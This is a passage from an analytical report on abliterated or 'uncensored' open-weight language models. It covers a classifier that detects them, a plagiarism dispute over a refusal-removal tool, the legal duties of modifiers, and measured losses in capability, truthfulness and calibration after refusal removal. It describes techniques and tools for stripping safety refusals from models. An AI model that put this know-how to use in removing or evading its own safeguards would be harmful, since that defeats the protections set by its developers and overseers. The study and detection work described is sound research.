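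For example, Nous-Capybara-7B-V1.9 was built from a Mistral model with no moderation and trained on three datasets stripped of refusals and similar material. Readers who know this can guess that the model seldom refuses, even though its name doesn't indicate it.

UFinder does the same on a larger scale. It builds a graph in which each point is a model or dataset and each link records that one came from another. It turns the description, declared parents and type of each point into a list of numbers, h, and then updates each point v using its neighbours u:

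h′(v) = Σ α(v,u) × W × h(u)

W is a table of numbers that the program learns from examples, and α sets how much each neighbour counts. A final step uses h′ to estimate how likely the model is to be uncensored. The researchers trained the program on 1,218 models described or listed as uncensored and 1,218 whose official descriptions mentioned safety training.

UFinder's results matched the labels for 98.9% of the models held back from training, compared with 85.4% for a Llama model asked to read the card and 74.2% for a keyword search. The researchers also ran 84 of the models that UFinder had flagged and judged all of them to be uncensored.

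The 98.9% probably overstates how well UFinder would find hidden cases, because the correct answers came from descriptions and listings of models that somebody had already labelled. About 92% of the candidates came from searches for terms such as "uncensored" and "NSFW", so a model with a neutral name and no declared parent would probably never have entered the graph. UFinder's known errors include flagging Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, apparently because its model card warns about unpredictable output, and missing a model with "uncensored" in its name that had no description or recorded links.

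### A dispute over a closed tool

The uploader HauhauCS had 22 models with refusals removed, which together had more than 5 million downloads a month in April 2026. On each model card, HauhauCS claims zero refusals on 465 test prompts and no loss of ability, but doesn't explain the method.

That month, DreamFast alleged in *reaper-abliteration analysis* that HauhauCS's private tool is a disguised copy of Heretic. Heretic's licence lets people modify the program if they keep its copyright notices, say that their version is modified, and share it under the same licence. DreamFast says HauhauCS did none of these things.

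DreamFast recovered deleted releases of a program called reaper-abliteration, whose code and records carry HauhauCS's name. The program shares 31 function names with Heretic and 30 of the 32 phrases Heretic uses to recognise refusals, including some that are oddly cut off. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, reviewed the code and called it plagiarism. He knows Heretic better than anyone, but he is also the injured party if the allegation is true. Reaper-abliteration is about three times the size of Heretic and has features Heretic lacks, so it is not a plain copy, but coincidence seems unlikely to explain so many shared details.

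The evidence linking this program to the published models is weaker. HauhauCS has never publicly said which tool made them, and DreamFast assumes it was this one because of the names and timing of the releases. The weights of one Qwen3-4B model provide some support. Its edits had a median cosine similarity of 0.966 with those in an existing Heretic model, while new runs of Heretic reached at most 0.862. This suggests a close connection for that model but is little evidence about the other 21.

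HauhauCS had answered questions about methods before the allegation. In March 2026, the uploader told one user, "Currently it's my own private methods and tools", and told another who asked about sharing them, "Not for now. But may change in the future." HauhauCS also said in a Reddit comment that the approach varies with the type of model. HauhauCS does not seem to have replied publicly to the allegation, which remains unproven.

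HauhauCS has made one claim that outsiders can test, saying on Reddit that these models tend to show roughly 10% of the KL divergence of a Heretic version. DreamFast measured five pairs and found between 52% and 407%. HauhauCS has not published the prompts or settings behind the 10% figure, so the two may have measured differently. But without those details, a downloader has no good reason to rely on the claim.

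### Does any law require modifiers to document changes?

The main European rules almost certainly don't apply to someone who only removes refusals. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies such a model also becomes a provider, as a rule of thumb, only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, the duties cover only the modification.

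Training a model with 10 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, so the threshold would be 2 × 10²³. Abliteration mostly involves running the model, which takes about two operations per weight per token. A modifier who processed 100 million tokens while looking for a good edit would use 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or one hundred-thousandth of the threshold. Fine-tuning on the same amount of text would take three times as many, still far below the threshold.

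If nobody can establish how much computing power was used to train the original model, the guidelines use a fixed threshold of about 3.3 × 10²² operations for most models, which is also far more than these modifications need. Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification matters here, because very little can remove most of a model's refusals. The Act also exempts many free and open-source models from the duty to keep technical documentation.

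California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires people who make or substantially modify a generative AI system for public use to post a summary of the training data, however much compute they used. That could cover someone who fine-tunes a model to make it "uncensored". The requirement does not suit abliteration, which edits a model without training it and so involves no new training data to summarise.

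The original model's licence may impose a more direct duty. Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, which requires anyone who distributes modified files to mark them prominently as changed. Jewitt and colleagues note that courts have treated such conditions as enforceable. But the notice doesn't have to explain how the files were changed, and to enforce the condition, the copyright holder would first have to identify the uploader, who may be anonymous.

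## Does removing refusals make a model less capable?

Removing refusals usually reduces a model's ability only slightly, but some edits do serious damage. The damaged versions carry the same labels as the others, and in one comparison the most downloaded version was among the worst.

### The original claim

The belief that removing refusals reduces capability only slightly goes back to the research that led to abliteration. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) edited 13 chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights and gave the original and edited versions the same tests of knowledge, school science and school maths. For 11 of the 13 models, every edited score fell within the 99% confidence interval of the original. Among the largest models in each family, changes in maths scores ranged from −0.7 to +1.5 points. Only scores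 on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, dropped consistently.

The tests could miss a modest loss in capability. Llama-2 70B solved 53% of the maths problems, for example, with a 99% confidence interval of about 3.5 points either way. The team also tested the models without their chat templates, as a public leaderboard did at the time, and acknowledged that all of its measures were flawed. The team made all 13 edits with one method, whereas community modifiers use many.

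### What the tests ask

Later studies mostly draw on the same small group of public tests.

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| MMLU, MMLU-Pro | Answer multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects (the Pro version is harder) |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer 198 multiple-choice science questions on which PhD candidates scored about 65% |
| ARC | Answer multiple-choice questions on grade-school science |
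| HellaSwag | Pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene |
| BBH | Solve a mixed set of hard reasoning tasks, including spotting sarcasm |
| GSM8K | Solve grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic |
| IFEval | Follow instructions that a program can check, such as using a keyword a set number of times |
| HumanEval, MBPP | Write short programs that work |

Testers can score a multiple-choice test without having the model write anything, by checking which option it gives the highest probability. GSM8K, IFEval and the programming tests require a written answer, so they can also reveal a model that starts an answer well and then goes wrong.

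Most of the studies report changes in percentage points, but one reports relative changes, which look larger. A fall from 40% to 30% is 10 points, or 25% in relative terms.

### Where the losses were small

Tests of newer models mostly support the original claim. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) edited ten models with 4 billion to 32 billion weights and compared the 42 resulting versions with the originals on MMLU-Pro, GSM8K, IFEval, HumanEval and MBPP. The average change across the five tests ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. Young also examined eight community versions, at least four of which stayed within 1 point of the originals on average. These averages can hide a larger loss on a single test, as with one version of OLMo-2-32B that lost 13.2 points on MBPP.

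*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested six models with the refusal direction removed and, as a control, with a random direction removed instead. On 1,000 MMLU questions, removing the refusal direction changed scores by at most 2.1 points, and removing the random one by at most 0.6. (The paper reports the larger change as 2.1% of the original score, but a fall from 74.7 to 72.6 is 2.8%.) The models could write only four tokens per question, so this test would not detect a loss of coherence in long answers.

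*Willing but Unable* (2026) reports that abliterated models of three sizes still wrote syntactically valid programs more than 93% of the time. A valid program can do the wrong thing, so this result rules out only severe damage to coding ability.

The versions of a small Google model that DreamFast compared give a better idea of what people download. Of the 16 that were abliterated without further fine-tuning, 13 scored 0.2 to 2.0 points higher than the original on GSM8K. On IFEval, one of those 13 matched the original and the other 12 scored 0.7 to 4.4 points lower.

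### Where the losses were large

The other three abliterations in that comparison each lost more than 20 points on GSM8K. One of them, the most downloaded of all 23 versions, lost 20.9 points on GSM8K, 14.4 on IFEval and 11.7 on MMLU-Pro. The other two were the nearly identical pair, so they count as one case.

Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, found that the damage can depend on the tool. The study has complete before-and-after scores for three models, each edited with three tools. Changes on GSM8K ranged from +1.51 to −18.81 points, and both extremes came from Yi-1.5-9B. The original model solved 70.9% of the math problems, compared with 72.4% after editing with one tool and 52.1% after editing with Heretic. Heretic barely changed Mistral-7B's score, which went from 48.5% to 48.4%. No MMLU or HellaSwag score moved by more than 1.6 points, so testing on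 those two benchmarks alone would not have revealed the damage to Yi.

A later comparison by Abliterlitics suggests that maths scores can collapse because a model doesn't finish its reasoning. It tested twelve versions of a larger Gemma model that reasons at length before it answers. Eight stayed within 1.4 points of the original on GSM8K, and the other four lost 10.5 to 28.8 points. In most of those four versions' additional failures, the model never finished reasoning and gave no answer. The original failed to finish 7.6% of the problems, and the worst version failed to finish 38.2%.

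When that version did finish, it was right 86.0% of the time, compared with 88.7% for the original. Abliterlitics treats this as evidence that the model's mathematical ability is largely intact. But a model may get stuck mainly on the harder problems, which would make the scored ones easier on average, and an unfinished answer fails the user as much as a wrong one does. The same version also lost 22.4 points on MMLU-Pro, where it did not have to write out its reasoning.

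FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI, which develops models for military use, measured how capability loss grows as the edit gets stronger (*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, 2026). They abliterated one of the company's models, derived from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, at 24 strengths. They also tested a public abliterated version of Google's Gemma 3 12B. The table shows relative changes from each original model, along with KL divergence, the measure of change that uploaders often quote.

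| Edited model | KL divergence | General tests, average | GPQA Diamond | GSM8K | IFEval | Military tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military model, moderate edit | 0.43 | −2.3% | −3.4% | +0.3% | +4.4% | −2.0% |
| Military model, strong edit | 1.22 | −5.6% | −11.8% | +0.8% | +5.8% | −14.3% |
| Military model, heaviest edit | 2.62 | −10.3% | −14.6% | −1.7% | +6.8% | −34.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B, public version | 0.10 | −12.3% | −27.8% | −18.2% | −8.0% | not reported |

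The general average includes TruthfulQA, which accounts for most of the loss from the moderate edit. The other six general tests fell by only 0.4% on average. The Gemma model's losses were much broader. (The plain mean of its seven changes is 13.4%, so the paper may have weighted them to arrive at 12.3%.)

The stronger edits lowered scores on the military tests far more than on the general ones. A company that checked only public benchmarks would therefore have underestimated the damage to the work it cared about. FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that the military needs models built for the purpose, a conclusion that favors their employer's business. However, their own figures for the moderate edit show that abliteration can also do fairly little damage.

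### Which changes could be chance?

A benchmark is a sample of questions, and a different sample of equal difficulty would give a slightly different score. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions. For a model that gets 87% of them right, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.87 × 0.13 / 1,319), or about 1.8 points. For a model that gets 34% right on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, it is about 6.6 points. The difference between two models' scores includes the uncertainty in both, so it has to exceed roughly 2.5 points on GSM8K and 9 on GPQA Diamond to be statistically significant.

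None of the maths gains in DreamFast's comparison pass this test, because the largest was 2.0 points. DreamFast still concludes that abliteration can improve maths, and notes that 15 of the 23 versions (16 in the table) beat the original. But it compared all 23 with a single run of the original. If that run was slightly unlucky, most of the versions would look better than they are. Even the two versions with identical weights differed by six questions.

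No GPQA Diamond result in that set passes either, including the apparent 4.0-point gain by the badly damaged, most downloaded version. But that version's losses on GSM8K and IFEval are far too large to be chance, as are the four large maths losses in the Abliterlitics comparison.

In Young's 2025 results, the 18.81-point loss is well outside the margin of error, but the 1.51-point gain is within it. A 4.5-point maths loss in a third model, DeepSeek-7B, just exceeds the combined margin of about 3.8 points. The 27.8% fall for Gemma 3 12B on GPQA Diamond is less certain. If the original model scored 40%, the fall would be about 11 points, not far above the margin for so few questions. The 18.2% fall on GSM8K is stronger evidence because that test has many more questions.

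A paired comparison, which looks only at the questions that exactly one of the two models got right, can detect smaller differences. The version with the largest maths gain in DreamFast's set solved 27 more problems than the original, a 2-point gain. If it solved 60 that the original missed and missed 33 that the original solved, the margin for the difference would be about 1.4 points and the gain would count as real. If the numbers were 120 and 93, the margin would be about 2.2 points and the gain could still be chance. DreamFast's tables give only the totals, which can't distinguish these cases.

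Testing many models on many benchmarks also produces some differences that look real but are due to chance. DreamFast's tables contain 230 comparisons between an edited model and the original, not counting TruthfulQA. Even if no edit had any effect, about 12 of these would be expected to fall outside a 95% margin.

None of these calculations accounts for random variation in the editing itself. Young made each edited model in the 2025 study only once, so another run of Heretic might have damaged Yi-1.5-9B less or more.

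### Why a low KL divergence is not enough

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. If P(i) is the original's probability for token i and Q(i) the edited model's, the KL divergence is:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × ln(P(i) / Q(i))

Suppose the original model begins a reply with "Sure" 60% of the time and "Here" 40% of the time, and the edit reverses those figures. The divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.6), or about 0.08. A change of this size may be harmless, because either opening could lead to a good answer.

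The opposite error is more serious for a downloader. Heretic and most of these studies measure divergence only on the first token of the reply, averaged over 100 harmless prompts. A model can begin every reply as before and still make a mistake in the fifth step of a maths problem. The prompts are also simple, everyday requests that may not use the abilities the edit damaged.

Mean divergence can also be misleading. One of the twelve versions in the Abliterlitics comparison had a mean of 0.84 but a median of 0.08, so a minority of the prompts accounted for most of the divergence.

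The studies include several models that lost capability despite low divergence. The public version of Gemma 3 12B had a divergence of 0.10 and lost 12.3% on general tests, while the moderately edited military model had a divergence of 0.43 and lost 2.3%. In Young's 2025 study, Heretic's version of DeepSeek-7B had the lowest divergence of eight models, 0.043, but lost 4.5 points on GSM8K. Its version of Mistral-7B had a divergence of 0.317 and lost 0.2 points.

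DreamFast calls KL divergence the most important measure and says damage becomes visible only above about 0.3. In the same comparison, three fine-tuned versions had KL divergences of 0.02 to 0.07 but lost 7 to 27 points on GSM8K.

In a 2026 study, Young compared first-token divergence with the change in ability across 56 edited models and found almost no correlation (−0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1). The two largest losses in ability both occurred at divergences of 0.1 or less, in a side experiment that adapted one editing method to the internal design of certain models. One of the two models, a version of Gemma-4-31B, lost 21.4 points on average and 53 on HumanEval.

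A measure that covers whole answers did better. Young took the original model's complete replies to 350 harmless prompts and calculated, for each token y, how much less probable the edited model made it:

divergence = average of [ln P(y) − ln Q(y)]

A model's distance from the original had a correlation of −0.48 with its change in ability, so models that moved further tended to lose more. The correlation is only moderate, so measuring this distance doesn't replace testing the abilities themselves.

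A high first-token divergence is still a useful warning. The three abliterations that lost more than 20 maths points in DreamFast's comparison had values of 0.92 to 1.10, far above the rest. Losses also generally grew with divergence in the military model. But the same value can mean different things in different models, so no single threshold is safe for all of them.

### Why the studies disagree

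The strength of the edit is the best-tested explanation for the loss of capability. FitzGerald and colleagues varied it within one model, so differences between models can't explain why the losses grew as the edit got stronger. They read through problems that the original solved and a heavily edited version did not, and found that the edited version's reasoning was as long as the original's but wrong more often. Abliterlitics found endless reasoning instead.

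The number of tensors an edit changes is a poor guide to how much capability the model loses. Two of DreamFast's versions have changes in the same 381 tensors, but the one with much larger edits lost 20.9 points on GSM8K, while the other gained 0.2. In the Abliterlitics comparison, a version with changes in only 12 tensors lost 15.1 points, and one with changes in 86 gained 1.4. A modifier's claim to have changed very little of the model is therefore weak evidence that its abilities are intact.

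How much capability a model loses also depends on the combination of method and model. Yi-1.5-9B kept its maths ability with two tools but lost much of it with a third, which did little harm to Mistral-7B. Young used each tool's recommended settings, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from that of the settings or from random variation in a single run.

Added fine-tuning explains some of the losses that people might blame on refusal removal. Four of DreamFast's 23 versions had extensive fine-tuning, and they lost between 3.6 and 26.5 points on GSM8K. Two of those four were not abliterated, including one trained on answers from Claude that lost 17.1 points, so fine-tuning alone can evidently cause losses this large. But two lightly fine-tuned adapters in the Abliterlitics comparison stayed within 1 point of the original on GSM8K. Nobody in these studies tested the same abliterated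 model before and after fine-tuning, which would show how much each step contributed.

Some of the points lost after fine-tuning were due to changes in how the models formatted their answers. Strict GSM8K scoring accepts an answer only if it follows a set marker, while flexible scoring takes the last number in the reply. The role-play version that lost 26.5 points under strict scoring lost only 7.0 under flexible scoring. The most downloaded version still lost 17.0 under flexible scoring, so formatting explains little of its decline.

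The choice of test also affects the results. The worst version in the Abliterlitics comparison lost 28.8 points on GSM8K but only 0.5 on HellaSwag. Another scored slightly above the original in maths but lost 16.9 points on a sarcasm-recognition task. Tests with short multiple-choice answers will tend to show less damage than tests that require long reasoning. Young's 2026 study switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may be one reason it found small losses, but Young did not repeat the tests with reasoning on.

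There is little evidence that larger models withstand editing better. Arditi and colleagues found small changes at every size they tested, and the worst loss in Young's 2026 study was in a 31-billion-parameter model. One community modifier's edit of the smaller Gemma model raised its GSM8K score by 0.5 points, while the same modifier's edit of the larger one lowered it by 15.1. The two edits also differed in extent, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size either. Abliterlitics describes its results as consistent with one author's statement that a private method works better on larger models, but it reports tests of that method on only one model size.

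Quantization is the least-tested explanation. Young's 2025 study ran both the original and the edited models at 8 bits, while DreamFast ran them at 16. Neither compared the same edited model at different precisions, so it is unclear whether an edited model loses more from quantization than an unedited one. Many people run edited models as 4-bit GGUF copies, which could lose more capability than the published figures show.

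## Does removing refusals change a model's truthfulness or confidence?

Removing refusals usually makes a model somewhat more likely to endorse popular falsehoods, even if its scores in maths and general knowledge barely change. The effect on confidence is less clear. In the one large experiment on it, stated confidence rose in one modified model and fell very slightly in another.

Truthfulness is how often a model's statements are true. Stated confidence is how sure the model says it is, in numbers or words. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the model is right. A model can also have a general disposition, such as optimism or caution, that affects its answers even when nobody can know the right one. Any of these can change without the others. For example, a model that makes more mistakes but becomes less confident may be as well calibrated as before.

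### How to measure calibration

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 75 of them are right. Its confidence is 15 percentage points too high. Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this to answers with different levels of confidence. Testers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

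ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total. If the same model gives another 100 answers with 60% confidence and 60 are right, that bin has no gap. The ECE is then ½ × 15 + ½ × 0, or 7.5 points. A low ECE doesn't make a model useful, because a model that guesses coin tosses with 50% confidence has an ECE of about zero.

Unmodified models are often badly calibrated too. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline questions that the supplied documents can't answer, reports an expected calibration error of 41 to 58 points on the questions models answered. Their stated confidence was at the maximum in over 73% of cases, although their accuracy was only 40% to 69%. Chat training may be partly responsible. In *HACK* (2025), about 20% of one Mistral model's false answers had a certainty of at least 0.5, while in its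 chat version about the same share had at least 0.9. A model with refusals removed may therefore have inherited its poor calibration, so measuring the modification's effect requires a comparison with the original.

### The fall on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that many people would answer falsely, such as what happens if you swallow chewing gum. Testers score it in several ways. MC1 checks whether the model gives the highest probability to the best answer in a list. MC2 measures the total probability it gives to all the true answers. A third score uses answers the model writes itself.

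All 13 models that Arditi and colleagues edited scored lower on TruthfulQA afterwards. The losses ranged from 1.0 points for Llama-2 70B to 5.9 for Yi 6B, with an average of 3.2. In each of the five model families, the larger models lost less than the smaller ones, and the largest lost 1.0 to 3.5 points. With 817 questions, the margin of error on a single score can be as high as 3.4 points, so some of these losses could be chance if taken alone. But if each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, all 13 would have fallen only about once in 8,000 tries. (Related models tested on the same questions aren't fully independent, so the true odds are less extreme.)

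The losses were often larger in the 23 versions of a small Google model that DreamFast compared. All three TruthfulQA scores fell in every version. The table shows the median loss in percentage points, with the range in brackets.

| Score | 19 versions with abliteration | 4 versions without it |
|---|---|---|
| MC1 | 5.3 (0.7 to 11.5) | 2.0 (0.5 to 3.7) |
| MC2 | 6.3 (0.3 to 15.7) | 1.9 (0.7 to 3.3) |
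| Written answers | 6.5 (0.9 to 14.4) | 4.2 (0.6 to 8.7) |

The versions without abliteration also lost points, so other modifications can lower these scores. The two that lost the most on written answers were fine-tuned on answers from Claude and Gemini.

General damage doesn't explain the pattern. One abliterated version gained 1.4 points on the maths test GSM8K and matched the original on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, but lost 6.6 points on MC2. The version trained on Claude's answers lost heavily in maths and dropped 12.5 points on MMLU-Pro, but lost only about 1 on MC2. Someone who modifies a model and tests only its maths and knowledge could therefore miss a loss of truthfulness. Even Young's November 2026 comparison has no test of truthfulness.

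### Why refusals and truthfulness might be connected

Arditi's team suggests that TruthfulQA overlaps with the subjects chat models often learn to treat with caution, because it includes questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. One question is why the government lies about the truth that UFOs are alien ships. The original Llama-3 8B rejected the premise. The edited model answered that there was no definitive proof, but then listed reasons why governments might hide the truth, such as preventing panic.

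An edited model can still correct a false premise. When the researchers asked their edited Llama-3 70B for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, it replied that there was none and explained why the Earth is round.

DreamFast's data also suggest a possible link between hedging and truthfulness. One maker published three edits of the Google model. An edit aimed only at its hedged, neutral answers lowered its MC2 score by 3.3 points, abliteration alone lowered it by 6.4, and the two together lowered it by 11.1. Perhaps the caution that makes a model hedge also helps it avoid popular falsehoods. But these are three versions of one model, and a random edit of similar strength might also have lowered the score.

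### Careless editing, or the removal itself?

Abliteration methods differ in how carefully they choose what to remove. Better tools should eliminate the drop in TruthfulQA scores if careless choices cause it. But if removing refusals itself lowers the scores, downloaders should expect the drop even when the modifier is skilled.

Two informal investigations posted online in 2026 examined this question. In one, an experimenter compared two abliterated versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. huihui-ai made one with a script that uses a rule of thumb and doesn't test the result. The experimenter made the other with Arditi's method, which screens many possible edits and rejects those that noticeably change the model's behaviour on harmless prompts.

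The experimenter had predicted that careless abliteration caused about 75% of the loss. On MC2, the original scored 58.4%, huihui-ai's version 51.3% and the careful version 52.2%. The careful method avoided only 0.9 of the 7.0 points lost, or about 12%, and the experimenter concluded that the other 88% was intrinsic to abliteration. A small check with 39 prompts suggested that the careful version hadn't simply kept more of its refusals.

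The result counts against the bet, but it shows only that one careful method harmed one model nearly as much as one careless method did. It doesn't show that 88% of the loss is unavoidable. The bet also relied on a poor comparison. The experimenter expected a loss of about 1.4 points from a careful edit because Qwen-72B had lost that much, but several of the smaller models in Arditi's study had lost 4 to 6.

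*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test. It compares the usual way of choosing a refusal direction with a search that also penalises changes to the model's answers to harmless requests. The table shows the loss on TruthfulQA in percentage points.

| Model | Usual method | Improved search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.0 | 4.4 |
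| Gemma 2 9B | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.5 | 2.9 |

The improved search reduced the loss by 40% on average but never eliminated it. The reduction ranged from 10% for Qwen2.5 3B to 61% for Qwen2.5 14B, so a result from one model is weak evidence about another.

DreamFast's comparison suggests that some of the loss in truthfulness grows with the amount of refusal removed. Twelve of the versions refused fewer than 40 of 400 harmful requests. The four of these that refused fewer than 10 lost 6.3 to 9.3 points on MC2, while the other eight lost 2.1 to 5.8. Two of the four have identical weights, so they count as one case. The pattern does not hold among the versions that refused more often, some of which are badly damaged. One of them had lost most of its refusals but only 0.3 points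 on MC2. It did lose 3.6 points on written answers, so even this edit may have done some harm.

### When the model writes its own answers

The other informal investigation tested whether the fall was caused by the multiple-choice scoring. In some TruthfulQA questions, several false options mean nearly the same thing, so a model can find the correct answer by picking the odd one out. Simple tricks of this kind can reach about two-thirds accuracy without looking at the question. The investigation therefore showed each model one true and one false answer to each of 790 questions and checked which answer the model assigned the higher probability.

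An abliterated Qwen model, apparently the careful version from the first investigation, preferred the true answer 46.3% of the time, down from 49.9% for the original. Llama-3.1-8B also got worse, but Yi-1.5-9B and Gemma-2-9B showed no clear change. Differences in answer length, word frequency and fluency explained at most 3% of the variation between questions, so the edited models had not simply come to prefer smoother sentences.

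The effect was larger when the models wrote their own answers. The share of Qwen's answers with at least one false claim rose from 18.6% to 30.6%, and Llama's rose from 42.2% to 47.7%. Gemma's barely changed, from 31.5% to 30.8%. Many of the new errors were invented details in otherwise correct answers. When asked who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", the original Qwen answered that the composer was unrecorded, while the edited version confidently named one.

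Language models graded these answers and agreed only moderately with human graders, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the same automated graders assessed both versions of each model, and they seem unlikely to be biased against the edited Qwen and not the edited Gemma.

The investigation also included a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones using only Qwen's internal activity. It was right 87.3% of the time before the edit and 86.7% after. The investigation's conclusion was that the edit left the model's knowledge intact but made it more willing to state popular falsehoods. That is plausible, but a classifier can find information that the model doesn't use when it answers, so the result shows that the information is still there without showing that the model would otherwise have answered correctly.

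The finding for Gemma conflicts with the 8.3-point loss that Wollschläger and colleagues measured for the same model. They used the ordinary multiple-choice score and may have removed a different direction. Applying both scoring methods to the same edited Gemma would help show whether the loss is real, but nobody seems to have done this.

### 21,600 stock predictions

Fafuła looked for changes in disposition, using a task where knowledge helps little. The models played the research director of an investment fund and predicted whether a share on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall in the coming week. Each model received the same analysts' notes and the transcript of a debate between optimists and pessimists, then gave a prediction, a time horizon, its reasons, a confidence from 0 to 1, and one sentence arguing against its own decision.

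Fafuła tested an original model and a version abliterated by huihui-ai from each of two families, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Each of the four models made 5,400 decisions, with five attempts at each prediction for 60 companies over 18 weeks. The original models never refused the task in their 10,800 decisions, so any difference between the two versions of a model was a side effect of abliteration.

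The table shows how each abliterated model differed from its original, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets for the main results.

| Measure | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a rise | +12.2 points (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 points (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Average stated confidence | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
| Length of the sentence of self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
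| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |
| Words such as "although" per 100 words | 0.79 to 2.18 | 1.29 to 2.28 |
| Predictions with a one-week horizon | −0.2 points | −42.0 points |

Both modified models were more optimistic than the originals. A rising market can't explain this, because both models in each pair received the same evidence. The gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell, at 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. The added optimism did not make the models better at predicting, and Fafuła found no sign of skill in any of the four.

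The modified Gemma used fewer words of doubt but reported slightly lower confidence. Its lower confidence did not make it less consistent. In all four models, the five attempts at a prediction agreed with one another 91% to 95% of the time. Users could therefore be misled if they judge a model's certainty by either its tone or the confidence it reports.

Fafuła had registered three predictions in advance, and only the one about optimism was clearly confirmed. The second was that abliterated models would make fewer decisions with a confidence of 0.45 or less. Such decisions made up at most 0.2% of the total in every model, so the test showed almost nothing. Fafuła then tried a cut-off of 0.60, chosen after seeing the data. Low-confidence decisions rose from 16% in the original Gemma to 30% in the modified one, the opposite of the prediction.

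The third prediction was about words that express doubt. Fafuła was supposed to choose the words before the experiment but did so afterwards, and therefore treats this result as exploratory. If the list includes words such as "although", the modified Gemma appears to express more doubt than the original, not less.

The other departures from the plan are less worrying. Fafuła analysed the five attempts separately instead of combining them, but treated each week as a single unit when calculating the margins of error, which is more cautious. The plan allowed Fafuła to add the 40 medium-sized companies only if the first 20 large ones showed an effect. Fafuła based that decision partly on a Gemma run later discarded because of its faulty chat template, but the replacement run also showed an effect.

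The experiment covers one task, in Polish, with one assigned role and one set of sampling settings. The market also did well in most of the 18 weeks. Fafuła acknowledges that the optimism could be a more general positivity, which only a test outside finance could show.

huihui-ai made all the edits, and its exact procedure isn't fully public. Fafuła argues that because the same modifier edited both families, the opposite changes in confidence must come from the original models. But huihui-ai may have edited the two differently, and the experiment tested only one edit of each. It also lacked a control edit unrelated to refusal. The results show that these two modified models behave differently from their originals, but not that removing refusals caused the difference, rather than some other effect of the edit.

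### What higher confidence would mean for calibration

Fafuła did not calculate a calibration error, so what follows is an inference. If a model is right about half the time regardless of its stated confidence, higher stated confidence makes its calibration worse. Both versions of Qwen almost always reported a confidence above 0.60, so they would have been overconfident in every bin, and their expected calibration error (ECE) would equal average confidence minus accuracy.

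Suppose the original Qwen had an average confidence of 0.70 and was right 50% of the time, giving it an expected calibration error (ECE) of 20 points. The modified version's average confidence would be 0.809, and with the same accuracy its ECE would be 30.9 points.

The modified Qwen predicted rises more often, which might have made it slightly more accurate in a rising market. The index of large companies rose in 12 of the 18 weeks. Switching 7.4% of predictions from "fall" to "rise" would have added about 2.5 points of accuracy if two thirds of the switched predictions had been right. Even then, the calibration gap would have grown by more than 8 points. Gemma's change in confidence is too small to matter much.

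This reasoning applies to tasks where accuracy is close to chance. On an easier task, an overly cautious model could become better calibrated if its confidence rose. Fafuła has published all 21,600 decisions, so anyone with the share prices could check the actual gap.

### Hallucination, admitting ignorance and flattery

No one seems to have directly measured how removing a model's refusals changes its expected calibration error (ECE) or its sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The closest thing to a measurement of hallucination is the informal test of written answers, which covered only three models and one set of questions.

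If removing refusals also made a model less likely to say "I don't know", the model could hallucinate far more without losing any knowledge. *KGHaluBench* (2026) shows a similar difference between two unmodified models. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each answered 38.8% of its questions correctly, but Llama declined to answer about 31% and gave false answers to 30.0%, while Gemma declined under 3% and gave false answers to 58.7%.

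It is unclear whether abliteration changes a model's truthfulness or confidence. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that safety refusals have a different internal pattern from refusals made because the model lacks an ability or the question is unclear. That suggests someone could remove safety refusals and leave the others. But the patterns share a core, and steering a model along any of them had similar effects on how often it refused.

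*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that five models gave direct answers to 78% to 92% of unanswerable questions after researchers suppressed the models' internal signal for "I don't know". The models declined without attempting an answer only 4% to 16% of the time, compared with 35% to 70% after a random change of the same kind. Abliteration targets a different signal, so these figures show a possible risk but not how often it occurs in abliterated models. A direct test would put the same unanswerable questions to a model before and after abliteration.

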